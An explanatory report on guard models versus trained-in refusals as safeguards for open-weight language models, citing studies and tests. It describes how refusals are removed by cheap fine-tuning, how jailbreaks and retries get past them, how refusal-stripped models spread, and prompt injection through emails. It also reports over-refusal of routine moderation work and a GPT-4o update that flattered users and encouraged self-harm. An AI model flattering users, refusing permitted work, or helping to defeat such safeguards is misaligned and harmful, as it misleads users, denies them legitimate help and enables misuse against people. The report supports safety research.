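# Guard models and trained-in refusals as safeguards for open-weight AI models

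## What the two safeguards are and whom each can stop

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Many developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and let customers send requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

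The developer of an open-weight model has two common ways to keep it from helping with fraud, weapons-making and other harm. The developer can train the model to decline harmful requests, which produces a trained-in refusal stored in the model's own weights. The developer can also supply a guard model, a separate model that reads requests, answers or both and classifies them as allowed or not under a written policy. Researchers call safeguards inside the weights model-level safety, and they call the guards, filters and monitoring around the model system-level safety. Many developers provide both. People disagree about how useful each is after release, when the deployer, meaning whoever runs the model for themselves or for others, decides which safeguards to switch on.

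### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, which are the numbers produced by training, but usually not the details of how they were made. This makes open weights different from open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none of them included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. The weights are still enough for anyone to run the model without permission.

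That independence is much of the appeal. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists as advantages private hosting, with no data going back to the developer, and a stable base that the developer cannot later change or retire. But a company that serves a closed model from its own machines can watch for misuse, ban customers, quickly tighten filters or take the model down. It permanently loses these controls if it releases the weights, because copies then run on private systems it cannot see.

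Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but every existing copy would keep working as before. At release, OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that attackers could use fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) to get past the refusals, and that the company could then neither add protections nor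 revoke access.

A mistake that nobody can take back matters more as the models improve. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model matched a score that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier.

### How training puts refusals into the weights

Llama 2-Chat, which Meta released in July 2023, is long out of date, but it remains a useful example because *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes its training in unusual detail.

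In pretraining, the first stage, the model learned to predict text from 2 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) of public data. A model at this stage has not been trained to refuse and continues whatever text it receives. Meta's team chose not to remove toxic material from the data, partly so that later users could adapt the model to tasks such as detecting hate speech. The refusal training that followed therefore changed what the model would do with its knowledge but did not remove that knowledge.

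The next stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked examples. Annotators wrote 27,540 prompts, each with the answer they wanted. For the safety examples, they wrote requests that might draw out something harmful, varying the topic (theft, self-harm, unqualified medical advice) and the manner of asking (role play, false premises, misspelling), and then wrote a safe answer to each. Training adjusted the weights to make those answers more likely. The model learned the pattern quickly, and after a few thousand safety examples the team stopped writing them and moved on to comparisons.

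Comparing two answers is easier than writing a good one. An annotator wrote a prompt, saw two responses from different versions of the model and picked the better, or for safety work the safer. Meta collected over a million such choices, covering helpfulness and safety together. The team used them to train reward models, which take a prompt and a response and return a single number as a score. For a prompt *x*, a chosen response *c* and a rejected response *d*, the basic form of the quantity that training tries to make small is

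−log σ( r(x, c) − r(x, d) )

where *r* is the score and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one, the penalty is about 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the penalty is about 2.13. Over many comparisons the reward model comes to rank responses roughly as the annotators did. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, since the two aims can pull against each other: detailed instructions for making a bomb are helpful in a sense, and unsafe.

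The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the team used those scores to train the chat model. In one method, the chat model wrote several answers to the same prompt, the reward model scored them, and the team fine-tuned the chat model on the highest-scoring answer. In another, an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusted the chat model's weights after each batch of answers to make high-scoring answers more likely. The team trained five successive versions, collecting new comparisons along the way so that the reward models stayed accurate as the chat model changed.

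Touvron and colleagues compare how two versions of their model answered the prompt "Write a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars". An early version, which had been through supervised fine-tuning only, wrote a usable plea from a traveller who had lost everything in a robbery. The final version declined, explained that such emails are unethical and possibly illegal, and offered to help with something else. The developers chose this single example, so it doesn't show how often the refusal works, but it does show the behaviour the training was meant to produce.

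Meta also found that more safety training led to more false refusals, in which the model turns down a harmless request. The team trained six variants on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding anything from none to all of roughly 100,000 safety examples. Safety scores rose with more safety data and helpfulness scores stayed level, though both sets of scores came from Meta's own reward models. False refusals stayed rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05% with all the safety data. They were much more common on 210 harmless prompts that the team had designed to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack.

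Developers have since changed how they teach models to refuse. OpenAI trained the refusals in its gpt-oss models with deliberative alignment, a method that has a model reason over written safety rules before it answers. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says that earlier models learned to handle risky scenarios one at a time, while its newer Muse Spark model also learned the reasons behind the rules, which should help with cases nobody foresaw. All of these methods build refusals into the model's weights, so the refusals come with the download and need no installation, but anyone who can change the weights can change them.

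### One request, in a product and at home

The scam email also shows where a guard model sits. Suppose a company has built a writing assistant on an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, and a customer types in the request.

The company's software receives the text before the main model does and passes it to the guard. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Meta's first guard model, lists four inputs such a guard needs: the policy, as a numbered list of forbidden categories with plain descriptions; the conversation; an instruction to judge either the user's side or the model's side; and the format for the verdict. Meta's guard answers "safe" or "unsafe", and adds the category number if the text is unsafe. Here it should return "unsafe" and the number for criminal planning. The company's software then shows the customer a stock message, and the main model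 never sees the request. The guard only issues verdicts, and the company's own code does the blocking, so a deployer can ignore the verdicts or act on only some categories.

If the guard misses the request, the text goes to the main model, which may refuse because of its training. If the model writes the email instead, the software sends the whole exchange back to the guard with an instruction to judge the answer. This output check is useful because a harmless question can get a harmful reply. Inan and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how to buy a tiger in America and is told to steal one from a zoo. An "unsafe" verdict keeps the email from reaching the customer. The company can also log the attempt and close the account if it sees a pattern.

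The email gets out only if all three checks fail. If each missed one harmful request in ten, and missed them independently, one in a thousand would get through. The real figure would probably be higher, because wording that hides a request's purpose from the guard may well hide it from the main model too. Adding checks also blocks more harmless requests. If each check stopped one harmless request in a hundred, the three together would stop nearly three in a hundred.

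Most of this is absent when someone runs a model at home. The smaller gpt-oss model can run on an ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a much larger model, which runs on a pair of high-end desktop Macs. If someone has downloaded only the main model, the scam request goes straight from the keyboard to the model, and the answer goes straight back to the screen. Nothing checks the request or the answer, and no company keeps a log. A missing guard doesn't imply bad intent, because a guard is a separate download that takes up memory and slows things down, and a person using a model for their own letters may see no reason to install one.

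Only the trained-in refusal remains, if the person chose a version that has one. Meta published the plain pretrained Llama 2 alongside Llama 2-Chat, and Touvron and colleagues warned that the plain version needed further safety measures before anyone deployed it. Even if the model refuses, the user can keep trying in private, whereas a hosting company might notice the repeated attempts and step in. When AISI's testers gave hacking tasks to DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, it occasionally refused, but they got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

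People can also use an open-weight model through a hosting company, and several began serving Muse Spark Open on the day of its release. The host holds the weights, and either the host or a business building on its service can add a guard, so for the host's customers the situation is closer to the writing assistant than to the home computer.

### Four people and three positions

The table describes the situations of four people who might use the same open-weight model, assuming that the developer trained refusals into the version they use.

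| Who | Guard model | Trained-in refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A customer of someone else's product | Present if the deployer installed one. The deployer controls it, and the customer cannot switch it off. | Present unless the deployer has altered the model. The deployer controls the weights, and the customer cannot touch them. |
| An honest developer who fine-tunes the model for a business task | Present if this developer adds one. The developer controls it, and fine-tuning the main model leaves the guard's own weights alone. | Present at download. The developer now controls it, and may weaken it without meaning to. |
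| A person running the weights as shipped, with no guard | Absent. The person could add one and has not. | Present, as the original developer left it. The person could change it and does not. |
| A person set on removing every safeguard | Absent. The person controls the whole set-up and leaves it out. | Present at download. The person controls the weights and will try to strip it out. |

A guard can stop the customer in the first row, and it can protect the honest developer's own customers if the developer installs it. It can't stop the people in the other two rows. The refusal is the only safeguard in the third row, which is the main reason to debate its value. Training refusals into the weights does little more than delay harm if most of the harm from open-weight models comes from the determined people in the fourth row. But if a good deal of it comes from people who would accept a harmful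 answer but wouldn't bother to modify the model to get one, refusals could prevent much of it.

Some people favor guards because they think safety belongs in the finished product, where the deployer knows the users and can screen every input and output, as Meta's guidance for Llama 2 recommended. Others also want refusals trained into the weights, because that safeguard is at least present in every copy. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because its weights would be public. A third group considers both safeguards removable, since a user can switch off a guard and enough fine-tuning can undo any refusal. They conclude that developers should either build something more durable into the model or withhold the weights.

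Casper and colleagues make much of the technical argument for that last view, although they also call filters valuable to release alongside a model. Meta is mentioned under both of the other views. A developer can hold parts of all three, and the practical disagreement is often about what to work on next and whether to release a given model at all.

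## The case for relying on guard models

The scam email that Llama 2-Chat declined to write was an easy case, because the request called it a scam. A more careful scammer would leave that word out. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) base an argument on this problem, using the example of phishing, in which a criminal emails people to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. A good phishing email reads like ordinary office mail. The scammer might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a file. The harm is in the file, which the model never receives. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing any emails, which would also shut out marketers and everyone else.

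Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in biology. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask general questions about synthetic biology, and a student could ask the same ones. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model.

They make an exception for AI-made child sexual abuse material, which they want models to refuse to produce because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They treat memorized copyrighted text similarly. They originally listed sexual images of people who had not consented, then withdrew the example because a model can't determine who has consented. They still consider it worthwhile for a model to refuse to make any nude images, whereas refusing to write any emails would be absurd. The argument for guard models therefore leaves a fair number of cases to trained-in refusals, and it is strongest for harmful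 requests that look innocent.

A guard model has much the same problem with those requests, since it reads the same email and doesn't have the attachment either. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in email scanners, blacklists of malicious links, and human analysts who can review everything an account has asked for. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) extends the argument to agents, which take actions as well as write text. An agent does harm when it goes beyond what the user authorized, and the text it reads may not show where that limit lies. The paper recommends giving agents only the permissions they need and enforcing the limits outside the model. Such permission checks are also system-level safety, but they don't need a guard model. The better argument for guards is that a deployer, who knows something about the context, can write the guard's policy.

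### Who should set the rules

Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) asks developers to write a content policy for their own product, such as one against helping with scams, that takes account of its users, its industry and local standards. If a user asks how a Ponzi scheme works, refusing is the most cautious response and a full answer is the most helpful. A children's app and a course for fraud investigators could reasonably choose differently. If a guard model enforces the policy, each developer can edit it, but if the refusal is trained into the weights, the people running the course have to retrain the model or work around the refusal.

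Models trained to refuse harmful requests can also refuse harmless ones. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues built XSTest, a set of test prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Llama 2-Chat refused many of these questions. Models have since become much better at this test. In results that DeepSeek collected from an independent leaderboard in April 2025, six models scored between 94 and 98 out of 100 on XSTest, which also tests whether models refuse harmful requests.

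General-purpose models still sometimes refuse routine content moderation work. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten such models conversations on sensitive subjects and asked them to list which rules of a written policy each conversation had broken. GPT-5.5 refused in 7.9% of cases and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro in 6.1%, while Grok-4.3 almost never refused.

Some people think the user should decide what a model refuses. Eric Hartford, who publishes open-weight models with the refusals left out, argued in a 2023 essay, *Uncensored Models*, that American norms shouldn't govern users everywhere, that novelists need to write villains, and that a computer should do what its owner asks. His engineering argument was that developers who want to add their own values need to start from a model without somebody else's. That same year, the French company Mistral released its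 first model with a chat version that had no moderation mechanism, and invited the community to help work out guardrails. Mistral later added a moderation service, which *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) lists among the closed tools that developers can use with open models.

Few large developers would rely on guards alone. In its guide, Meta recommends using safety training and system-level safeguards together. Google tells developers who build with Gemma, its family of open-weight models, to consider risks in both the application and the model, and it describes output classifiers as working with safety training. François and colleagues, whose paper came out of a gathering of open-source supporters, say safety is at least as much a property of the system as of the model, but they still call the safety of the underlying model crucial.

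### How a guard reaches a verdict

Llama Guard is a small language model that Meta made by fine-tuning the smallest Llama 2 model on part of a set of 13,997 labelled examples. Inan and colleagues gave it separate instructions for judging requests and answers because the two carry different risks. Users mostly ask for information, and models mostly provide it.

Because the guard's verdict is always the first token it generates, a deployer can also use the probability of "unsafe" as a score. A cautious deployer might block anything above 0.3, and a more permissive one might block only above 0.8.

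Meta trained the guard to follow whatever policy its prompt contains. For some harmful training examples, the team removed every violated category from the prompt and changed the correct answer to "safe". The guard learned to ignore harms that the policy doesn't mention, so a deployer can drop a category without retraining. The original guard handled only text. Llama Guard 4, from 2025, also handles images, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of Meta's releases.

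Google's guard, which *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes, takes one policy at a time. Its prompt states a single principle, such as a ban on hate speech, and asks whether the text violates it. The answer starts with "Yes" or "No". In its simplest form, the score is

P(Yes) / ( P(Yes) + P(No) )

where P is the probability that the model gives to each word. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. A deployer can set a different threshold for each kind of harm, but has to put a separate question to the guard for each one. Google published the guard in three sizes, because a small one answers faster and costs less to run.

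OpenAI went further with the flexible policy in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced two open-weight guards that reason through a developer's policy before classifying anything. They have no default policy, so the developer must supply one. A gaming forum could write rules about cheating and change them the next day. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI acknowledged that classifiers trained on large datasets still do better on complex tasks. Other open guards include IBM's Granite Guardian, NVIDIA's Aegis, the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) explains that Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for deployers with different tolerances.

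Custom policies work less well when the rules interact. Zhang and colleagues wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations. The easiest had about 16 separate rules. The next added exceptions and conditions like those in real policies. The hardest had a similar structure but used invented terms that could not have appeared in any model's training data. The table gives the share of conversations for which a model identified every broken rule and no others.

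| Model and method | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | In invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reading the whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, reading the whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, judging one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The guard did much better when the researchers gave it one rule at a time with the relevant context already organized, but this takes many more runs per conversation. An exact match is also a demanding standard, since a guard that only has to block bad conversations needs to detect only one broken rule, and a typical conversation in this test broke about six. Still, a deployer who writes a long policy full of exceptions can't assume an open guard will apply it as written.

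### What guards add in tests

In 2024, Meta tested Llama Guard 3 with its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. In English, screening both requests and answers cut the violation rate by 86% and raised the false refusal rate by 102%. Screening only the answers cut violations by 75% and raised false refusals by 25%.

To illustrate those percentages with hypothetical numbers, suppose that a model without a guard answers 100 harmful requests and wrongly refuses 40 harmless ones. Screening only the answers leaves 25 harmful answers and 50 false refusals. Screening the requests as well leaves 14 harmful answers and about 81 false refusals. Adding the request check therefore stops 11 more harmful answers but turns away about 31 more harmless requests. That trade could suit a service that handles questions about explosives better than a recipe app. A deployer can also switch individual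 categories on and off.

The gains were smaller in other languages, with full screening cutting violations by 59% in French and 51% in Thai. Llama 3 already had refusal training, so the guard was catching what that training missed. Because Meta didn't test the guard on a model without refusal training, these figures can't show that a guard could replace it.

DeepSeek's results come closer to that test. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study, found that the open-weight model R1 gave harmful responses to a substantial share of unsafe prompts, and called this unsurprising because R1 hadn't had extensive safety training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an external check that DeepSeek adds in its own service. Software compares each user's message with a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation and eleven written safety standards to another general-purpose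 DeepSeek model, and uses that model's verdict to decide whether to withdraw the exchange.

The company tested R1 with and without this check on 1,120 questions in Chinese and English. It then combined its test questions with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model past its safeguards. GPT-4o labelled the answers. The table's last column is the share left after subtracting unsafe answers and rejections.

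| Test | Unsafe answers | Rejections | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions, R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
| Plain questions, with the external check | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |
| Jailbreaks, R1 alone | 85.9% | 1.9% | 12.2% |
| Jailbreaks, with the external check | 4.3% | 87.3% | 8.4% |

This is strong evidence that an outside check can stop most unsafe answers from a model with weak refusals. Against jailbreaks, the check removed about 95% of the unsafe answers. On plain questions, the share of safe answers fell by five percentage points, so the check also replaced some answers that had been safe. All the questions concerned sensitive subjects, so the test doesn't show how often the check would interrupt an ordinary conversation. DeepSeek wrote both the safeguard and the questions.

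*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), an outside comparison of ten public guards on 1,445 prompts, reports less encouraging results. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy was 91.0% on prompts from public datasets and only 33.8% on 145 new prompts. The drop for one of the Granite Guardian models was only 6.5 points. Young suspects that some guards' training data included the public prompts. The new prompts may also have been harder, because Young designed many of them to hide a harmful purpose behind a professional one.

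The Llama Guard versions in that test let through at least 97% of harmless prompts but caught no more than 22% of harmful ones. The low catch rate may partly reflect different definitions of harm. Three quarters of the prompts that Young counted as harmful came from jailbreak collections, while Llama Guard's policy lists harmful subjects, so it could correctly call a jailbreak safe if the text didn't ask for anything on the list. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that on standard tests of harmful responses, Llama Guard 3 caught 54%, Llama Guard 4 53% and WildGuard 72%. These rates are well below what Meta's 86% might lead a deployer to expect.

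Guard developers publish many of the comparisons between guard models, and rankings change with the tests. Google found that its 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma beat WildGuard by 4.3 points on F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a guard misses harmful text or flags harmless text. In *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), the same model averaged 62 on six tests of responses, while WildGuard averaged 81. A deployer would do better to test a few guards on examples from their own product than to pick the top scorer in a published table.

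Guards can also flag harmless prompts, much as a main model can falsely refuse them. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several guards on harmless prompts containing words that often appear in attacks. Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite flagged more of the prompts as the number of those words increased. Moving the decision from the main model to a guard makes the rate of such errors easier to adjust, but it doesn't eliminate them.

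One experiment compared guards with a safeguard that works through the main model. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) studied models that had become less likely to refuse after harmless fine-tuning. On coding tasks, PING, a method that makes the model itself more likely to refuse, did better than either Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard for every model but one. Using PING and a guard together did better still. This supports the usual advice to have both, and counts against using guards alone.

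### If nobody switches the guard on

These results depend on the guard running. The main objection to relying on guards for open-weight models is that anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the guard. DeepSeek says that open models have a more serious jailbreak problem because local copies lack its external check. It advises developers to add a similar check, but they can ignore that advice.

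Narayanan and Kapoor have two replies. One is to ask about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. If a scammer can already get a convincing email from last year's model, a new model without a guard makes little difference. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automatically finding software vulnerabilities, and substantial for making intimate images without consent. But they made the judgment about software in early 2024, when open models were far weaker, and the risk needs to be reassessed for each stronger release. A low marginal risk also makes the absence of guards matter less, but it isn't evidence in favor of guards.

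Their other reply is to require companies that host open or closed models for other people to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. A host can see when an account makes hundreds of suspicious requests, and the threat of suspension or prosecution may deter some people. Lawmakers could also require these hosts, and businesses that build products on open-weight models, to run a guard, which would cover all of their customers.

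Even there, the protection would be uneven. François and colleagues report that safety tools for open models often don't work together, which makes them expensive to install, while most closed models already come with some filtering. They say that where the law is unsettled, concern for a company's reputation is often the main reason to use safety tools. A little-known company therefore has less reason to use them. Existing filters mostly cover English text in chatbots, so a business could comply with a rule that required "a guard" and still miss much of what its users do in other languages or with images.

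The duty to use a guard model hardly affects people who run a model on their own computer, because they are both the deployer and the user, and nobody else sees their requests. A law could require them to install a guard model, but criminals would ignore it and honest users rarely need one.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that rules for hosts won't be enough, and they look to defences that apply after someone has used a model. A phishing email written at home still has to get past the recipient's mail scanner. Someone planning a biological attack still has to obtain materials, and a supplier can check who is buying. These defences work whichever model the person used, with or without a guard, although they burden everyone else. They do little about abuse images made and kept on a private computer, because the harm doesn't depend on getting past any such check. Those images are also the clearest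 case in which Narayanan and Kapoor want the model itself to refuse.

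## Whether trained-in refusals are futile once weights are public

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They do want models to refuse to make abuse images, but they treat this as an exception. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) accepts several of their points but rejects the general claim that safety is not a model property. O'Keefe thinks some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that developers have to work out which is best in each case.

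On a home computer with no guard model installed, any safeguard has to be in the model itself. Trained-in refusals come with every copy of the version that has them, take up no extra memory, and work for people who have never heard of guard models.

Trained-in refusals help some people who have no plan to misuse a model. Suppose someone who uses an open-weight model to write letters is going through a bad month and asks it about ways to hurt themselves. No company sees the message. A model with safety training may decline and encourage them to get help, while a plain pretrained model may continue with the subject. This person is unlikely to look for a version with the refusals removed, as is a teenager who asks on impulse for something cruel to send to a classmate.

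Safety training can also protect users from other people. If a model works as an agent and reads someone's email, a stranger can hijack it by sending a message with hidden instructions, such as an order to forward private documents. The owner of the computer has good reason to keep the training that prevents this. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a Chinese open-weight model for this weakness, using simulated emails, calendars and documents. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the publicly available attacks CAISI tried succeeded. CAISI had added no safeguards of its own, so the resistance came from the model. The model also held out longer than other open-weight models against an automated search for new attacks, though not as long as closed American ones.

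Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because the weights would be public, and reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". It didn't describe this training in its announcement, but the model card for a smaller open-weight model, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, gives some idea of the company's recent methods. Meta first trained Glimmer on selected examples of safe behaviour, including when an agent should use a tool, how it should handle permissions, and how it should resist planted instructions. It then used reinforcement learning that penalized policy violations and rewarded helpful answers to legitimate requests. Llama 2-Chat's training had much the same stages, but Glimmer's added situations for agents.

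Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open also invites developers to tune the model further. It doesn't say whether the safeguards survive that.

### How little fine-tuning it takes

Within months of Llama 2-Chat's release, researchers showed that refusals were fragile. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) compared models before and after fine-tuning on 330 harmful instructions. The models were the smallest Llama 2-Chat, with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its service. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of answers that got the worst score.

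| Model | Examples used for fine-tuning | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 harmful | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | A public set of ordinary instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Llama 2-Chat | 10 harmful | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama 2-Chat | 100 harmful | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2-Chat | A public set of ordinary instructions | 0.3% | 16.1% |

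Meta collected over a million human comparisons to train Llama 2-Chat, but fine-tuning the model on ten examples was enough to make it give the most harmful kind of answer half the time. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than 20 cents.

The results for ordinary instructions matter more to honest developers. Those examples contained requests a business might want its model to handle, and nobody had chosen them to weaken the refusals. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its earlier safety training as it learns new material, and that training it to be as helpful as possible may conflict with its tendency to refuse. Mixing safety examples into the new data reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it.

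Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, asked whether a model without its refusals would still be useful. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues report removing the safety training from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 without losing the model's general abilities. Three of the same researchers then did this to the 70-billion-parameter version, also for less than $200, after which it refused about 1% of harmful requests on two tests. The process was much faster by 2024, when Volkov's *Badllama 3* reported removing the safety training from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in one minute and from the 70-billion-parameter version in half an hour, each on a single graphics processor.

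Meta's refusal training had left Llama 2's knowledge in place, so it makes sense that the abilities survived. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request (reported in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*).

These experiments used models that are now old, but the weakness remains. Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model released in 2026, complied with every harmful request in one set of tests after Anthropic removed its restrictions.

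### Altered copies that anyone can download

How hard it is to remove refusals matters less if someone else has already removed them. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counted over 6,000 models with one common label for removed refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 for July 2026, but that figure includes two other labels, so the two counts can't be used to measure growth between May and July.

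Neither count shows how many people use these models or why, and the same altered model can appear many times in different sizes and formats. Still, someone who can't fine-tune a model can now find an altered one with a search, which weakens the case for refusals as a default. A scammer without technical skills, who might have been stopped by Llama 2-Chat's refusals in 2023, now only has to know that altered versions exist.

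The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* discusses a pilot test of how models respond to terrorist misuse. The results were poor overall, and the altered open-weight models had almost no guardrails left. But the removal of refusals can be incomplete. The maker of one altered version of GLM-5.3 says it still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests.

Hugging Face could make altered models harder to find. Its rules prohibit models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code, and in October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found the site still hosted others with similar descriptions. The rules are hard to apply because an altered model isn't necessarily meant for attacks. One developer of software for removing refusals says the software only turns a model into "an answering machine", and some people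 want such a model for fiction or security work.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering altered models to everyone. Stricter hosting rules could make altered models somewhat harder for casual users to get, but couldn't recall the copies people already have.

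Size may also limit who can use an altered model at home, though smaller models don't have this barrier. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and the desktop set-up that Meta promotes needs two computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. People without such machines will mostly use a hosting company, which can choose to offer only the original version.

### What CAISI found in Chinese models

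Some developers release models whose refusals are weak before anyone alters them. NIST (2025), which houses CAISI, reported in September that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. Just Security notes that in another CAISI test, a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams.

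CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 was more favourable. Its testers wrote 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Those jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed, so any answers it did give could be of little use. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. CAISI measured how fully the models answered but did not check whether the answers were correct.

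CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks of a different kind, which involved building working attacks on known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model never refused, in runs of up to 300 messages. CAISI concluded that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with attacks when the request isn't openly malicious. A security researcher might do the same work to find out how serious a flaw is, and Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example presents the same difficulty. In another July evaluation, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting similar work.

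CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers without a guard, to match what someone running them privately would have, but it tested the closed American models with their developers' system-level safeguards switched on. The gap between the Chinese and American models therefore reflects what users of each would encounter, and it's impossible to tell from CAISI's figures how much of it comes from better refusal training. A company that hosted GLM-5.2 with a guard might get quite different results. CAISI also describes its figures as a lower bound on misuse, since it didn't test versions with the refusals removed.

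GLM-5.3 doesn't seem to have improved much on GLM-5.2 in this respect. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic published this work and sells Claude, so it has an interest in the comparison. If the figures are right, an attacker had little to gain by removing GLM-5.3's refusals.

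The evidence from these models supports two criticisms, that users can remove good refusals and that some developers never provide them. Better training can fix only the second problem, but that would still help the many people who run a model without modifying it.

### Would guards be better?

One response is to give up on refusals and use guards instead. This works well for honest developers. Suppose a travel company fine-tunes an open-weight model on thousands of booking conversations. The model gets better at changing flights but also becomes more likely to answer harmful requests. The company's staff may never test for that, because their data was harmless. If they also run a separate guard, fine-tuning the main model doesn't change the guard's weights, so the guard will classify a given exchange exactly as it did before.

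The company still shouldn't ignore the main model. It can retest the model's refusals after fine-tuning and mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data, as Qi and colleagues did.

A person willing to fine-tune away a model's refusals won't install a guard that blocks the same requests. Leaving out the guard is easier than removing refusals, since it takes no examples, money or time. The experiments with harmful fine-tuning are therefore no reason to prefer guards to trained-in refusals for open-weight models that people run themselves. GPT-3.5 Turbo is different because OpenAI kept the weights and could inspect customers' training data, screen the fine-tuned model's answers and close accounts.

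### What refusals are worth as a default

If determined users can defeat both safeguards, refusals can be justified only by their effect on everyone else. Qi and colleagues and the Palisade researchers measured what people could do if they tried, but not how many people try. Counting downloads of original and altered models would help a little, though a download doesn't show what someone wants the model for.

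DeepSeek's R1, running without the company's external check, gave unsafe answers to a quarter of plain questions on sensitive subjects. Anyone running the original weights would get those answers without needing an altered version or a jailbreak. Better refusals would have prevented some of them, but it is much less certain how much harm that would prevent, because many unsafe answers lead to nothing and people can find some of the same information elsewhere.

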